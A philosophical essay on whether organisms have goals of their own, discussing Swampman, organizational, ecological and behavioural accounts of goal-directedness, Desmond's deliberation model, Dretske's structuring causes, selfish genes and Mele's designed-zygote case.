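Millikan calls a group a "real kind" if its members resemble one another for a reason, so that a science can generalise from a few of them to the rest. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of genes from a common stock and selection removes most harmful changes. Humans form a real kind in the same way. Davidson and Swampman also form one, because they have the same inner structure. But it does not follow that Swampman belongs to a real kind with other humans, who share Davidson's ancestry but not his exact structure. Millikan also doubts that physical likeness could define a wider kind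 that includes them all, because one could change Swampman molecule by molecule into a starfish or the Eiffel Tower without crossing any natural boundary.

This is a good argument against counting Swampman as a human being. It is a weaker argument that he has no goals, because some real kinds, such as gold, one of Millikan's own examples, depend on present structure. Things that keep themselves alive, or that steer, might form another such kind, and then there would be a natural boundary between Swampman and the Eiffel Tower.

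Karen Neander distrusts the intuition. In the real world, anything as intricately organised as a rabbit is the result of natural selection or a designer, so people get used to inferring functions from organisation. This habit can mislead them about imagined cases where the organisation has neither source. Fred Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard assembling a copy of his old car, with a fuel gauge whose needle does not move with the amount of fuel in the tank. It is tempting to call the gauge broken even though nobody made it to measure anything.

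The car example is a good reason to be careful about calling accidental things broken. But the gauge isn't trying to do anything, so the example doesn't help much in deciding whether Swampman is looking for water.

Like Garson, Millikan and Neander compare their theory to the chemistry of water. A liquid with a different composition would not be water, even if everyone called it that. Similarly, Swampman might only appear to have thoughts and desires. However, the composition of water explains how water behaves, for example why it dissolves salt. Selection explains why there are thirsty animals, but a thirsty animal walks around a fence to reach a pond because of the present state of its brain and body, and Swampman has such a state too.

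The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a difficulty about consciousness. Many philosophers think that what someone feels depends only on their physical state at that moment. In that case Swampman feels thirsty, and it is hard to see how he could without wanting a drink. Some selectionists, including Dretske, avoid this by denying that he is conscious.

### Papineau's change of mind

In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, the philosopher David Papineau admits that he too used to dismiss the intuition. Then a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill swamp people for meat. If they have no beliefs or desires, they have no plans that death would interrupt. Papineau agreed that killing them would be wrong.

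He also discusses an example from David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, in which a patient receives a brain implant that came together by accident in the laboratory overnight. The implant does everything the damaged part of the brain used to do. It would be absurd for the patient to complain that it had no history of selection.

Papineau's new reply distinguishes the role of a desire, which is roughly to make someone act in ways that would bring something about, from the state that fills that role. In the actual world, he argues, selection has shaped the states that fill it. In an imaginary world other states might fill it, and we would rightly care about the creatures that had them, just as a traveller dying in a desert would gladly drink a liquid that only behaved like water. This does not show that the theory is wrong about actual desires, any more than an imaginary liquid shows that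 chemists are wrong about water. Papineau accepts that the theory would be wrong if there were plenty of real swamp people.

With this reply, Papineau gives up much of what the argument was about. He allows that a creature without a history of selection could do everything that a creature with desires does, and that it could matter morally in the same way. Whether to call its states "desires" is then largely a question about how people use the word. His reply also works only for imaginary cases. The 20 gliding patterns that Hamon and colleagues found by random search are real, and they did not arise through selection. Nobody thinks the patterns have desires, but if they steer, selection is not part of what steering is, even in the actual world.

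### Could a very short history be enough?

Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, looks for a compromise. Suppose a fly was bothering the original man, so that Swampman comes into existence with his hand about to wave it away. He soon stops if there is no fly near him, but if there is one, he follows it with his eyes and keeps waving. Lalor argues that by then the states controlling his behaviour are about the fly, because his contact with it helps explain why they continue. On this view, Swampman would need about a second of history for his states to be about the fly.

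*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a post on an online forum, makes a similar suggestion by comparing Swampman to specks of dust in space that happen to spell "1+1=2". The dust drifts apart and nothing corrects it, while Swampman's brain starts adjusting his thoughts as soon as he looks around. A theory that considers only present structure may have to accept that the dust briefly means something.

These proposals suit thoughts about things Swampman has already encountered, but they suit goals less well because one can pursue a goal without any success. If there is no water in Davidson's house, Swampman may search all day without finding any, and he still seems to be searching for it. His contact with the house explains some of his behavior, but no contact with water explains why he keeps looking.

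### Selection pressure in the present

In *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?*, the philosopher Rosa Cao proposes that a trait's function is what it is under selection pressure to do, rather than what selection favoured it for in the past. Suppose that animals whose hearts pump 5 litres a minute have two offspring on average, while those whose hearts pump 4 or 6 litres have 1.8. A population near 5 litres will tend to stay there, whatever its history. If Boorse's accidental rabbits differed in this way and passed on the differences, their hearts would have the function of pumping from the first day. Learning can stabilise behaviour in a similar way, so Cao counts it as a source of functions too.

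The proposal also explains why a mayfly that lays its eggs on a car has made a mistake. Present selection still favours laying eggs where they can hatch, and the mayfly has failed to do this. So there is one less reason to think that only the past can explain its mistake.

But the proposal does no better than the selected-effects theory with Bedau's clay crystals, which are under pressure to split easily. It also has trouble with mules. Nearly all mules are sterile, so a mule with a strong heart has no more offspring than a mule with a weak one, and selection among mules cannot favour strong hearts. The selected-effects theory can explain the mule's heart because mules inherit their hearts from horses and donkeys, and selection favoured pumping in both species.

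Cao's possible answer is that the traits of well-adapted systems also set the functions of similar systems. A mule's heart would then be for pumping because mules are much like horses. Swampman, who has no population of his own, would get his functions from his similarity to humans. But this answer depends heavily on which similarities count, and an accidental object may resemble several things with different functions.

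### Goals from self-maintenance

Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno explain function without appealing to selection. On their organizational account, a part's function is what it contributes to an organization that in turn maintains the part. For example, the heart moves blood around the body, and the blood keeps the heart alive. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fermín Fulda explains how Moreno and Mossio get from functions to goals. Like Barandiaran and colleagues, they derive a living thing's standards from what it must do to go on existing, and they take its goal to be maintaining its organization.

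A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat turns wax into vapour, the vapour burns and gives off more heat, and the rising hot air draws in oxygen. The organizational account excludes the flame because the flame lacks organizational closure, in which each part depends on the others for its continued existence. It does not make its own wick or wax, and it has no separate parts that do different jobs.

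Requiring several interdependent parts excludes the flame, but it weakens the argument for norms. If a cell ought to do certain things because it would otherwise cease to exist, the same seems true of the flame. Defenders of the account need to explain why having such parts makes a condition for existing something a system *ought* to meet.

Fulda objects that many goals are not conditions for staying alive. An animal usually survives if it misses an insect or fails to cool itself slightly. A defender can reply that catching insects generally helps such animals stay alive, so a miss is a failure at something that contributes to self-maintenance.

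Mules are a harder case. Male mules often try to mate, although mating does not keep them alive and almost never produces a foal. The account can explain mating in horses by extending the organization across generations, as Jaeger does when he treats an egg cell as a continuation of its mother's organization, but this does not help with a mule that has no offspring. One could say that the mule has a mating goal because mating contributes to reproduction in horses and donkeys, but that explains the mule's goal by its ancestry.

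Fulda also thinks the organizational account misses what goals explain. If an animal turns left to reach food, its goal helps explain why it turned left and not right. That food keeps the animal alive doesn't by itself show that it would have turned right if the food had been there. Defenders of the account could add facts about how the animal steers, but then self-maintenance would be only part of the explanation.

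### Does history come back in?

Lightning made every part of Swampman, so at the first instant none of his organs exists because of what the others have done. If a part has a function only when the system has produced or maintained it, none of Swampman's parts has a function at the start.

In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) classifies organizational explanations as a "causal-consequence etiology", meaning that they explain why a thing exists by what its effects have brought about. Explanations by past selection have the same form, except that the effects helped a series of ancestors to reproduce instead of maintaining one body. Critics can therefore say that the organizational account replaces one kind of history with another.

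This history is much shorter, though, and requires no selection. Within seconds, Swampman's heart has pumped blood through its own muscle and is still beating partly for that reason. A defender could also say that no history is needed, as long as the parts are arranged so that they *will* maintain one another. Swampman would then have functions from the start.

The account has more difficulty explaining malfunction without appealing to the past. Lalor imagines having a heart attack just as an accidental double appears in the same condition. On the selected-effects theory, something is wrong with Lalor but not with the double, because the double's heart was never supposed to do anything. The organizational account gives the more natural answer that something is wrong with the double too, since it is clutching its chest and will die if its blood stops flowing.

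But suppose the double's heart had already stopped when it appeared, and its other organs were failing. This double has never maintained itself. Saying that its heart ought to be pumping would require comparing it to living people and explaining why they are the right comparison. The usual explanation is common ancestry, but the double shares no ancestry with them.

### Goals from behaviour

On Ernest Nagel's approach, a system is goal-directed if it shows plasticity and persistence, whether or not it was selected or maintains itself. Swampman shows plasticity because he would reach the tap from any room, and persistence because he would still reach it after any stumble. Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock accept these two signs of goal-directedness. They think something larger, which they call a "field," guides every goal-directed system.

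The main example in Babcock and McShea's *Agency as Internal Control* is the dung beetle, which hurries away from the dung pile with its ball before other beetles can steal it. It keeps to its course over stones and through grass by using the pattern of polarised light in the sky. That pattern is still there after a stumble, whereas a fixed series of steps stored in the beetle's brain would go wrong at the first one. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile.

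The experiments with shields show that beetles need the sky to keep a straight course, but not that the sky gives them their goal. A beetle could use the same light to walk back to the pile. Babcock and McShea agree that the beetle's internal machinery is necessary, and say that their theory does not predict which things will respond to a field. The theory therefore helps explain how a system stays on course, but explains less about why it heads for one place and not another.

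On this view, a stone falling down a well is barely goal-directed, and it is not an agent. Babcock and McShea reserve that word for systems that contain their own guiding fields, such as animals. They suggest that an animal's wants are large patterns of brain activity, which guide the smaller parts of the brain that control movement. A candle flame is presumably slightly goal-directed too, since it recovers from a puff of air and points upwards whichever way the candle is tilted.

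Many people will see the stone and the flame as reasons to reject the theory. Babcock and McShea reply that leaving out the simple cases gives an impoverished picture of goal-directedness. But if a stone has a goal merely because it ends up at the bottom of a well, being goal-directed implies very little, and most of the original question becomes a question about agency.

### Goals and opportunities

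Denis Walsh and Fulda defend an ecological account, which also starts from behaviour but requires more than reaching an endpoint. *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation* (Djedovic 2020) defines its three main terms. A *goal* is a state that the system reliably reaches in different ways. Its *repertoire* is the range of things the system could do in a given situation. *Affordances* are what the surroundings offer, given the system's goals and repertoire. An agent pursues its goals by biasing its repertoire in response to affordances.

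Fulda's example is a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left, and if it had run straight on, so would the cheetah. In general, suppose that a system does M in order to reach G in circumstances C. Two further things should then be true, other things being equal:

- If reaching G in C had required M\* instead of M, the system would have done M\*.
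- If its goal had been G\* instead of G, it would have done whatever G\* required in C.

The goal explains why the cheetah made this turn rather than another and gives a standard for judging the turn. The same pattern can appear in very different bodies. An amoeba has no legs or brain, but it hunts smaller cells by following chemicals and wrapping itself around its prey. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond creature, has several ways of avoiding an irritant and switches between them in a nonrandom order.

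A falling stone has no repertoire of behaviors to bias. If a ledge stops it, it stays there. A flame burns more or less strongly as conditions change, but it does not switch to another way of staying alight. A mule clearly qualifies as goal-directed, since it looks for a gap when a fence separates it from hay. Its attempts to mate can also be goal-directed, whether or not they could ever produce a foal. Swampman also qualifies as goal-directed from the moment he exists.

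| Does it have a goal? | Organizational account | Babcock and McShea | Ecological account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | No | Slightly | No |
| Falling stone | No | Minimally | No |
| Mule | Yes, but mating is hard to include | Yes | Yes, including mating |
| Swampman | Yes, at once or within seconds | Yes | Yes |

The ecological account fits ordinary judgement best in these four cases, but its three terms depend on one another. Hay is an affordance only for something with a goal and a way of using hay, and a goal is something a system pursues by responding to affordances. Fulda accepts this circularity and expects borderline cases.

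One such case is a guided missile that comes together by accident in a junkyard and chases passing aircraft. Fulda excludes ordinary missiles because their designers gave them their goals, but this one has no designer. It behaves just like a designed missile, so if behaviour is enough for agency, it is an agent. The organizational account can exclude it because the missile doesn't build or repair itself.

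### The same behaviour fits many goals

If reliably reaching an endpoint despite disturbances were enough to make it a goal, death would be a goal of a gazelle, because organisms die whatever state they start in, and recovering from an illness only delays this. The ground would also be a goal of a leaping gazelle, because it reliably comes back down.

The ecological account has a good answer to these examples, which is to test whether the animal looks for another route when the first is blocked. A gazelle whose waterhole is fenced off looks for another way to drink, but an old gazelle cured of an infection does not look for another way to die. Nor would a gazelle that landed on a high rock keep looking for a lower one. But the same test excludes the stone on the ledge, so Babcock and McShea cannot use the test without giving up one of their own cases.

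The test helps less when the rival goals would lead to the same behavior. Fulda says that a bacterium swims towards glucose because glucose offers nourishment. But its goal might instead be to reach glucose, whether or not the bacterium can use it. As long as glucose always nourishes the cell, both goals would produce the same swimming, so watching more cells would not help us tell which goal they have.

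Adler's mutant bacteria show the difference between the two goals, because they swam towards galactose that they could not digest. If they had been pursuing nourishment in the ecological sense, they should have ignored it, other things being equal. Fulda could say that other things were not equal, because the mutation had stopped the cells from digesting galactose. But treating the mutants as exceptions assumes that nourishment was the goal, and their behaviour gives no reason to assume it.

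An even stranger candidate for the bacterium's goal is the steady receptor activity that its feedback loop maintains. If we judge by persistence alone, this is a better candidate than glucose or nourishment, and swimming towards sugar is a side effect. Biologists who say that the bacterium swims in order to feed must be relying on something besides its movements, such as what keeps the cell alive or what helped its ancestors.

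### Can the accounts work together?

Fulda thinks the organizational and ecological accounts each provide half of what is needed. The organizational account explains how agents fit into the physical world, but treats goals as just another kind of cause. The ecological account shows what goals explain, but leaves the physical basis of agency unexplained. Nahas describes a similar trade-off, and thinks the ecological account may leave it too unclear which things it applies to.

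Fulda proposes that biologists first identify agents by how they respond to opportunities in pursuit of goals, then use organizational closure to explain how living things are able to do this. Physicists treat viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing, in a similar way. Honey, water and milk consist of different molecules, but physicists can describe how all three flow in the same terms by treating each as a continuous substance. There is no particular number of molecules at which viscosity begins. Friction between the molecules explains how a fluid comes to be viscous, but physicists don't define viscosity by it.

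The proposal solves the problem of the mule's mating, because closure now only has to explain how the mule can pursue its goals and no longer has to determine what they are. Swampman also passes both stages, since he behaves like an agent and his organs keep one another going.

However, physicists can measure viscosity by timing a steel ball as it falls through a fluid. If the ball sinks slowly enough, doubling the viscosity doubles the time, other things being equal. No comparable measurement of a bacterium's swimming shows whether its goal is sugar, nourishment or steady receptor activity. The first stage therefore leaves the goal undetermined exactly when behaviour fits several goals.

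Many kinds of molecule can make a fluid viscous, so by analogy many kinds of machinery, including the accidental missile's, could make something an agent. Fulda could exclude the missile by requiring closure, but closure would then be part of what an agent is, not just an explanation of how organisms manage to be agents.

Self-maintenance could have a larger role in the first stage. The bacterium's goal could then be nourishment, because nourishment keeps the cell going and mere contact with sugar does not. But the mule's attempts to mate would again have no goal. Past selection better explains those attempts and at least narrows down the bacterium's goal. However, relying on it would mean denying that a thirsty Swampman is looking for a drink.

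## Are the goals the organism's own?

A robot lawnmower cuts the grass, turns at the edge of the lawn and returns to its charger when the battery runs low. It does this because engineers built it to. The philosopher Hugh Desmond argues in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* that an organism is in the same position if natural selection has settled in advance how it responds. A mayfly that flies towards polarised light would be following something like an instruction, and selection would be the real cause of its behaviour.

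The objection applies to any account that treats agency as a kind of goal-directedness. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, required an agent to have a purpose, to pursue it as conditions change, and to be a cause of achieving it. The last condition excludes the marble in a bowl, but it is hard to say when a system meets it. Feedback is not enough, because an engineer can write feedback as a program. Desmond expresses the worry as B = f(Γ), where Γ is everything the organism senses, B is what it does, and f is the rule connecting them. If selection fixed the rule and the surroundings supply the input, the organism seems to have nothing left to do. Sapolsky makes a similar objection about people, but he attributes their behavior to their whole past, not just selection.

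### Breaking a tie

Desmond himself thinks agency begins where inherited goals leave the choice open. Suppose a lion approaches a grazing gazelle. The gazelle has inherited tendencies to feed and to run from large animals, and at some distance the two are equally strong. Whatever the gazelle does next breaks the tie, and Desmond counts the gazelle as the cause. He models this on cooling iron. The tiny magnets that make up hot iron point in all directions. As the iron cools, neighbouring magnets line up, although neither the laws of physics nor the starting state favoured the direction they end up with.

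Desmond compares this to a judge choosing a sentence. A judge who weighs the details of the case makes their own decision, while one who has to take off 25% for three mitigating factors and 30% for four only calculates, since the lawmakers who wrote the rule did the deliberating. But Desmond doesn't want ties to break at random. If nothing the gazelle sensed had broken the tie, he would call the result noise, whereas Mitchell thinks noise can help an animal act for its own reasons.

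But weighing can also follow a rule. A gazelle's urge to flee might be 100/d, where d is the lion's distance in metres, and its urge to feed might be its hunger on a scale from 1 to 10. A gazelle with a hunger of 2 would then run when the lion comes within 50 metres, and one with a hunger of 5 would wait until the lion is within 20. The response depends on the animal's own condition, and the two urges are exactly equal at one distance, but selection could still have tuned the whole rule. A lawnmower can weigh uncut grass against a low battery in the same way. Desmond accepts that an automaton could imitate deliberation like this. He thinks we have to judge case by case whether selection determined the outcome of the tie, and that the same animal can be an agent in some respects and not in others.

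He also discusses a rock balanced on a precipice, which could fall to either side until the wind tips it. He says the rock is not an agent because Newton's laws determine in advance how it responds to the wind. But the laws of physics also govern a gazelle's brain, so this reason should rule out the gazelle as well. If only responses fixed by selection rule out agency, the rock should qualify as an agent, since selection never shaped it. Desmond could answer that the rock has no goals to weigh, but then he needs a separate account of what makes something the gazelle's goal.

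### Bacteria and peahens

*E. coli* steers using several kinds of receptor that respond to different substances. One of them, Tsr, makes the cell swim towards the amino acid serine and away from another, leucine. When signals conflict, bacteria sometimes pause, which Desmond takes as a sign that the signals are evenly balanced. How strongly a substance attracts them is only loosely related to how much it helps them grow, so he doubts that finding food is the only function of steering. The receptors work in clusters, and he would count it in favour of agency if the make-up of these clusters turned out to be unique to each cell. He reserves judgement until researchers have studied how individual cells resolve conflicting signals.

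However, a goal's being peculiar to one individual is poor evidence that the goal is its own. Suppose two genetically identical cells are halfway between a source of serine and a source of aspartate, both of which attract them. One heads for the aspartate because it happens to have made a few more aspartate receptors. Selection did not determine in advance which way the cell would go, but the cell did not decide it either, any more than a lawnmower with a worn wheel decides to drift left.

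Desmond's other case is how peahens choose mates. They seem to respond to at least six visible features of a peacock's train, and to how fast he vibrates his feathers. They reject males with too few eyespots, but having many does not guarantee success, and researchers have found no single feature that does. Desmond thinks selection may explain the minimum, because males with more eyespots show fewer signs of infection. Above the minimum, each peahen may be weighing the features for herself.

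A fixed rule would produce the same pattern. Suppose peahens score two features from 0 to 10 and accept any male whose scores add up to at least 12. A male who scores below 2 on either feature fails, even with a perfect 10 on the other. So each feature has a minimum and neither guarantees success, although the peahen only adds two numbers. With seven features, it would take a lot of data to discover such a rule. The failure to find a simple predictor is therefore evidence that the preference is complicated, but it gives us little reason to think that selection left it open.

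### Could behaviour escape every program?

Desmond also argues, more ambitiously, that selection cannot always have settled what an organism does. Animals usually have incomplete and unreliable information about their surroundings. Mathematicians call these situations "partially observable" decision problems, and in 1999 Omid Madani and colleagues proved that some questions about them are undecidable. Desmond concludes that an organism's senses may fully determine its behaviour even though no set of commands could specify that behaviour.

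The conclusion does not follow. Madani and colleagues proved that no single program can correctly determine, for every problem of this kind with no limit on the number of steps, whether some plan has more than a given chance of success. This does not rule out a program that can act in such a situation. Similarly, no program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop, but each of those programs still runs by following its instructions.

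Animals also make a limited number of choices before they die. Suppose an animal chooses between two actions three times and gets one of two signals after each of the first two choices. It can face one situation at the start, two after the first signal and four after the second. That makes seven situations and 2^7 = 128 possible plans, and a program could check them all. With ten choices, there would be 1,023 situations and about 10^308 plans, too many for any computer to check. But an organism does not need the best plan, and selection can favor any plan that works better than its rivals. *E. coli*, for example, finds sugar with very poor information by tumbling less when conditions seem to be improving.

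Desmond also argues that selection cannot have shaped a response to a situation that no ancestor met. But a rule can cover cases that nobody anticipated. A pocket calculator, for example, correctly adds pairs of numbers that no one has added before. Even if no program could reproduce some behaviour, that would not make the behaviour the animal's own.

### Why is the signal connected to the movement?

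Fred Dretske looked for the difference in how an animal's wiring came about. His book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) distinguishes two kinds of cause. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates them with a thermostat connected to a garage door. On a warm day, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and closes a circuit, and the door opens. The rise in temperature is the *triggering cause*, which sets off the process. The *structuring cause* is whatever led someone to connect the thermostat to the door, perhaps the owner's wish to let the dog out in warm weather.

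Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. At first, the brain state that registers the light doesn't move the rat's paw. After training, the same state makes the rat press. The light triggers each press, but the structuring cause is that this state occurred when the light was on, which was when pressing brought food. For Dretske, what this state has meant in the rat's own life helps explain what the rat does.

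Dretske thought innate behaviour was different. Some moths dive when they hear a bat. They inherit the connection between the sound and the dive, which exists because the sound meant a bat to their ancestors. A moth that had only ever heard the sound from a harmless loudspeaker would still have the connection. A rat would not press when the light came on if the light had never had anything to do with food. He concluded that the rat acts for a reason of its own, in a modest sense, and the moth does not.

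In *Do-It-Yourself Understanding*, Dennett objected to the idea that an individual has to do this work for itself. Selection connects the sound to the dive because the sound meant a bat, just as learning connects the light to the lever because of what the light meant. Both keep connections that have worked and discard others. Dennett saw no reason it should matter whether this happened within one lifetime or over many. Learning also depends on the past. If the experimenter disconnected the food dispenser this morning, the rat will still press at first, because of what the light meant yesterday.

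Dretske's answer uses an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. If a school admits only children who can read, its admissions policy explains why everyone in the class can read, but not why any particular child can. That depends on who taught the child. Selection is like the admissions policy because it affects which moths exist without changing any of them. Learning, however, changes the individual that later acts. Garson similarly doubts whether selection explains any particular zebra's stripes.

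This difference is real, but it is not obviously a difference in ownership. The child's teacher is as much an outside influence as the admissions policy, and so is the experimenter who decided which light would bring food. Learning also relies on inherited mechanisms. The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls in its gill when its siphon is touched, and the response becomes stronger if the touch is paired with a shock to the tail. Lockery and Stich report that the shock strengthens an existing connection between the neurons that sense the touch and those that move the gill. The slug did not choose to have that connection or to find shocks unpleasant.

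The rat's desire for food is also inherited. In *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Ludwig (1993) says that Dretske identifies a basic desire for something with an animal's tendency to form connections that lead to it. A rat that learns to press a lever has found its own way to get what it already wanted, so on Dretske's view, learning hardly gives the rat goals of its own.

Ludwig doubts that a history of learning is needed even for that. If we were convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, he says, we would still explain what they did by their reasons. But learning does make an important difference, because it lets the individual correct itself. A bird that has eaten a foul-tasting monarch butterfly learns to avoid monarchs, while others of its species that have never tasted one may still try it. Experience changed the first bird's behaviour and could change it again. This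 is a reason to think it has more control over its behaviour than a moth does, wherever its taste in butterflies came from.

### Do the genes own the goals?

If the goals do not belong to the organism, they might belong to its genes. As Desmond and Huneman describe the view that Richard Dawkins made popular, an animal may seem to look for food for its own sake but does so for the benefit of its genes, which get copied when the animal does well.

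Males of the mouse-sized Australian marsupial *Antechinus* look like victims of such an arrangement. They all die at about eleven and a half months old, at the end of their only mating season. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, describe how testosterone starts the process at maturity. Males search for females and mate for long periods without eating or sleeping. Their stress hormones rise out of control, their immune systems collapse, their muscles break down, and they bleed internally. Males that hardly mate die too, so exhaustion from mating does not fully explain the deaths.

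*Sperm competition drives the evolution of suicidal reproduction in mammals* finds that sexual selection on individual males causes these deaths, which biologists have often explained as a sacrifice that leaves more food for the young. Suppose a careful male fathers four young in one season and has a 20% chance of surviving to father four more in a second and final season, for an average of 4.8. A male that fathers six in his first season but always dies from the effort does better. If careful males had a 60% chance of surviving, they would average 6.4, and selection would favour them instead.

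A gene for the fatal mating effort spreads in *Antechinus* because males that carry it leave more offspring. The gene's spread therefore conflicts only with the male's survival, not with his reproduction. This is awkward for accounts that derive an organism's goals from what keeps it alive. In the mating season, a male looks for females and keeps looking when something gets in the way, so mating seems to be his goal, even though it has become part of a process that kills him. Death does not seem to be a goal, since nothing suggests that he would look for another way to die if he survived.

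Castrated *Antechinus* males can survive past the mating season, but this doesn't show that genes have taken over the intact male's body. He had no earlier adult goals for the hormones to displace. If desires that arise from hormonal changes weren't an animal's own, the desires people acquire at puberty wouldn't be their own either.

Benefiting from behaviour is also different from having it as a goal. A brewery benefits when thirsty people buy its beer, but they are not trying to make it rich. A gene is even less likely than a brewery to have goals, because it cannot register how things are going and change course. In Big Biology's *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, Okasha says that none of his four concepts of an agent literally applies to genes. But he thinks it can be useful to describe a gene *as if* it were trying to spread, especially when its spread harms the organism.

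### Unity of purpose

Some genes spread even though they reduce the organism's own reproduction. Normally, half of a male fruit fly's sperm carry his X chromosome and half carry his Y. In *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males have an X chromosome with genes that destroy the Y-bearing sperm. Suppose a normal male has 100 offspring, 50 of which inherit his X, and a male with the sperm-killing X has only 80, all of which inherit it. The second male has 20 fewer offspring but passes on 30 more copies of his X. Something similar happens in certain plants with the genes in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. These genes pass to the next generation only through the mother, so pollen doesn't spread them, and some of them stop the plant from making pollen. The plant may still grow the stamens that would normally produce it.

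Okasha argues that we can treat an organism as an agent with a goal only if it has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its reproductive success. Similarly, if a person's aims contradicted one another badly enough, or their actions kept defeating their aims, we could no longer say what they were trying to do. The fly with the sperm-killing X is partly disunited, because its courtship helps it reproduce but its sperm production hinders it from doing so. The male *Antechinus* has unity of purpose, because the effort that destroys his body serves his reproductive success, as his other traits do.

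Most organisms come close to unity because they have evolved ways of suppressing internal conflict. The most important may be that each of a parent's two copies of a gene normally has a 50% chance of getting into a sperm or egg. A gene that cannot improve those odds leaves more copies mainly by helping the organism leave more offspring. The suppression is never perfect. Gardner and Ubeda (2017) survey the known kinds of conflict within genomes and discuss their role in human disease. Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023), in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, use the term "paradox of the organism" for the fact that organisms appear to act as coherent wholes although selfish genes and cancer cells could undermine them from within. Okasha treats unity as a matter of degree, and thinks that if it broke down too far there would probably be no organism left.

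Unity of purpose helps to show whether there is a single thing that could own the goals, but not whether it does own them. A lawnmower has near-perfect unity of purpose, because engineers chose all its parts to help it cut grass. And people's conflicting desires are usually still their own, as when someone wants both to stay in bed and to catch a train.

Parasites show the problem of ownership more clearly. A liver fluke that infects an ant makes it climb a blade of grass each evening and clamp its jaws to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant climbs with its own legs and nervous system, but reaching the top does not seem to be its own goal. Okasha uses the ant as another example of partial disunity, because its foraging serves its survival and reproduction but its climbing does not.

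Disunity is probably only part of the reason the climb does not seem to be the ant's own. The fluke also disrupts the steering system of an existing ant, making it do something it would not otherwise have done. Natural selection helped to produce that system rather than interfering with an ant that already had one.

### A life planned from the zygote

Desmond's objection might survive this distinction, because a designer can also shape someone from the beginning. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, in a world where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years, so she works out which zygote, or fertilised egg, will grow into a man who brings it about, and assembles that zygote atom by atom in a woman called Mary. The man, Ernie, grows up normally. Thirty years later he thinks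 carefully, decides what would be best, and does what Diana planned.

Many people feel that Ernie is not free or responsible for what he does. The next step in Mele's argument is that Ernie does not differ in any important way from anyone else in such a world, since earlier causes also fixed what everyone else would do. It follows that if Ernie isn't free, nobody there is. Mele does not endorse this conclusion, but he considers it a serious challenge to compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do.

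One compatibilist answer is that Ernie differs from evolved organisms because Diana designed him. Dennett has long argued that the past does not control us, because controlling something involves wanting it to be in a certain state and acting to get it there. Diana controls Ernie in roughly this sense, but natural selection controls nobody, since it has no wants or plans. Selection is also far less precise. Diana knows what Ernie will do on a particular day, whereas selection favoured broad tendencies that had helped ancestors on average. A gazelle inherits a tendency to run from lions, but nothing in its history was aimed at making it run from a particular lion on a particular day.

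This answer makes blind selection look less threatening than a designer, but it makes Ernie's freedom depend on something he could never detect. Suppose another man, Bert, grows from an ordinary zygote that happens to have the same structure as Ernie's, in an otherwise identical world. He has the same thoughts as Ernie and makes the same decision for the same reasons. It would be strange if Bert's decision were his own but Ernie's were not, when the only difference is what someone was thinking thirty years earlier.

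John Martin Fischer and other compatibilists therefore accept that the two men are alike and say that both can be responsible. They think responsibility depends on whether a person can understand reasons and act on them, and Ernie can. Diana's plan explains why he exists, but it does not make him worse at thinking. An opponent can argue instead that since Ernie is not free, neither is Bert. Mele's case does not settle the dispute, because the conclusion one draws depends on which judgement one is more confident about.

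To answer Desmond's objection, it is enough to show that either both men own what they do or neither does. If causes outside a creature's control take away its ownership of what it does, selection is only one such cause among many, along with the weather and the creature's parents. Desmond cannot accept that such causes take ownership away, because he thinks agency is compatible with determinism. But if they don't, selection doesn't either. A creature could not have chosen all of its goals anyway, since it would have needed some earlier goal to choose by. Mitchell says much the same about people.

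The lawnmower must then lack something other than a suitable origin. If a lawnmower, like Fulda's missile, came together by accident in a junkyard, no engineer would have decided how it responded, but cutting grass would seem no more its own goal than before. It would still not matter to the lawnmower whether the grass was long or short, and it could not learn that some lawns were not worth cutting. A rat can at least learn that its food has become disgusting and stop pressing the lever. *E. coli* falls between the two, because it needs food to survive but cannot learn that something it swims towards is useless to it.

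## Is the agency of organisms real, or a way of describing adaptation?

A biologist can explain how *E. coli* finds sugar by describing its receptors and motors, and can explain why it has them by describing how they helped its ancestors leave more offspring. Neither explanation mentions agency. Some biologists and philosophers think such explanations are incomplete, because they consider agency a real property of all living things. Others think the word adds nothing. A third group treats organisms as agents, much as economists treat households, because doing so makes the organisms' behaviour easier to predict.

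### Gaps in explanation by genes

The biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh argued in 2022 that agency is a real property of organisms. They define it as a system's capacity to help keep itself going by regulating its structures and activities in response to the conditions it meets. Quanta Magazine reports that they think agency helps fill three gaps left by gene-focused biology: how organisms come to have their traits, how traits pass from parents to offspring, and where new traits come from. *Explanatory gaps in evolutionary theory* traces the idea of such a gap to a 2019 paper by Laland and colleagues.

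One of their examples is a common weed of the genus *Polygonum*. Researchers gave some plants of a single genetic line little water and others plenty, then grew the offspring of both groups in equally dry soil. The offspring of the drought-stressed plants grew larger root systems that spread faster. Since the two sets of seedlings had the same genes and the same soil, something else must have passed from the parents to the seeds to cause the difference. Henry reports in *Transgenerational epigenetics prepares plants for drought* that the cause appears to be DNA methylation, the attachment of methyl groups to DNA, which can change how actively cells read particular genes.

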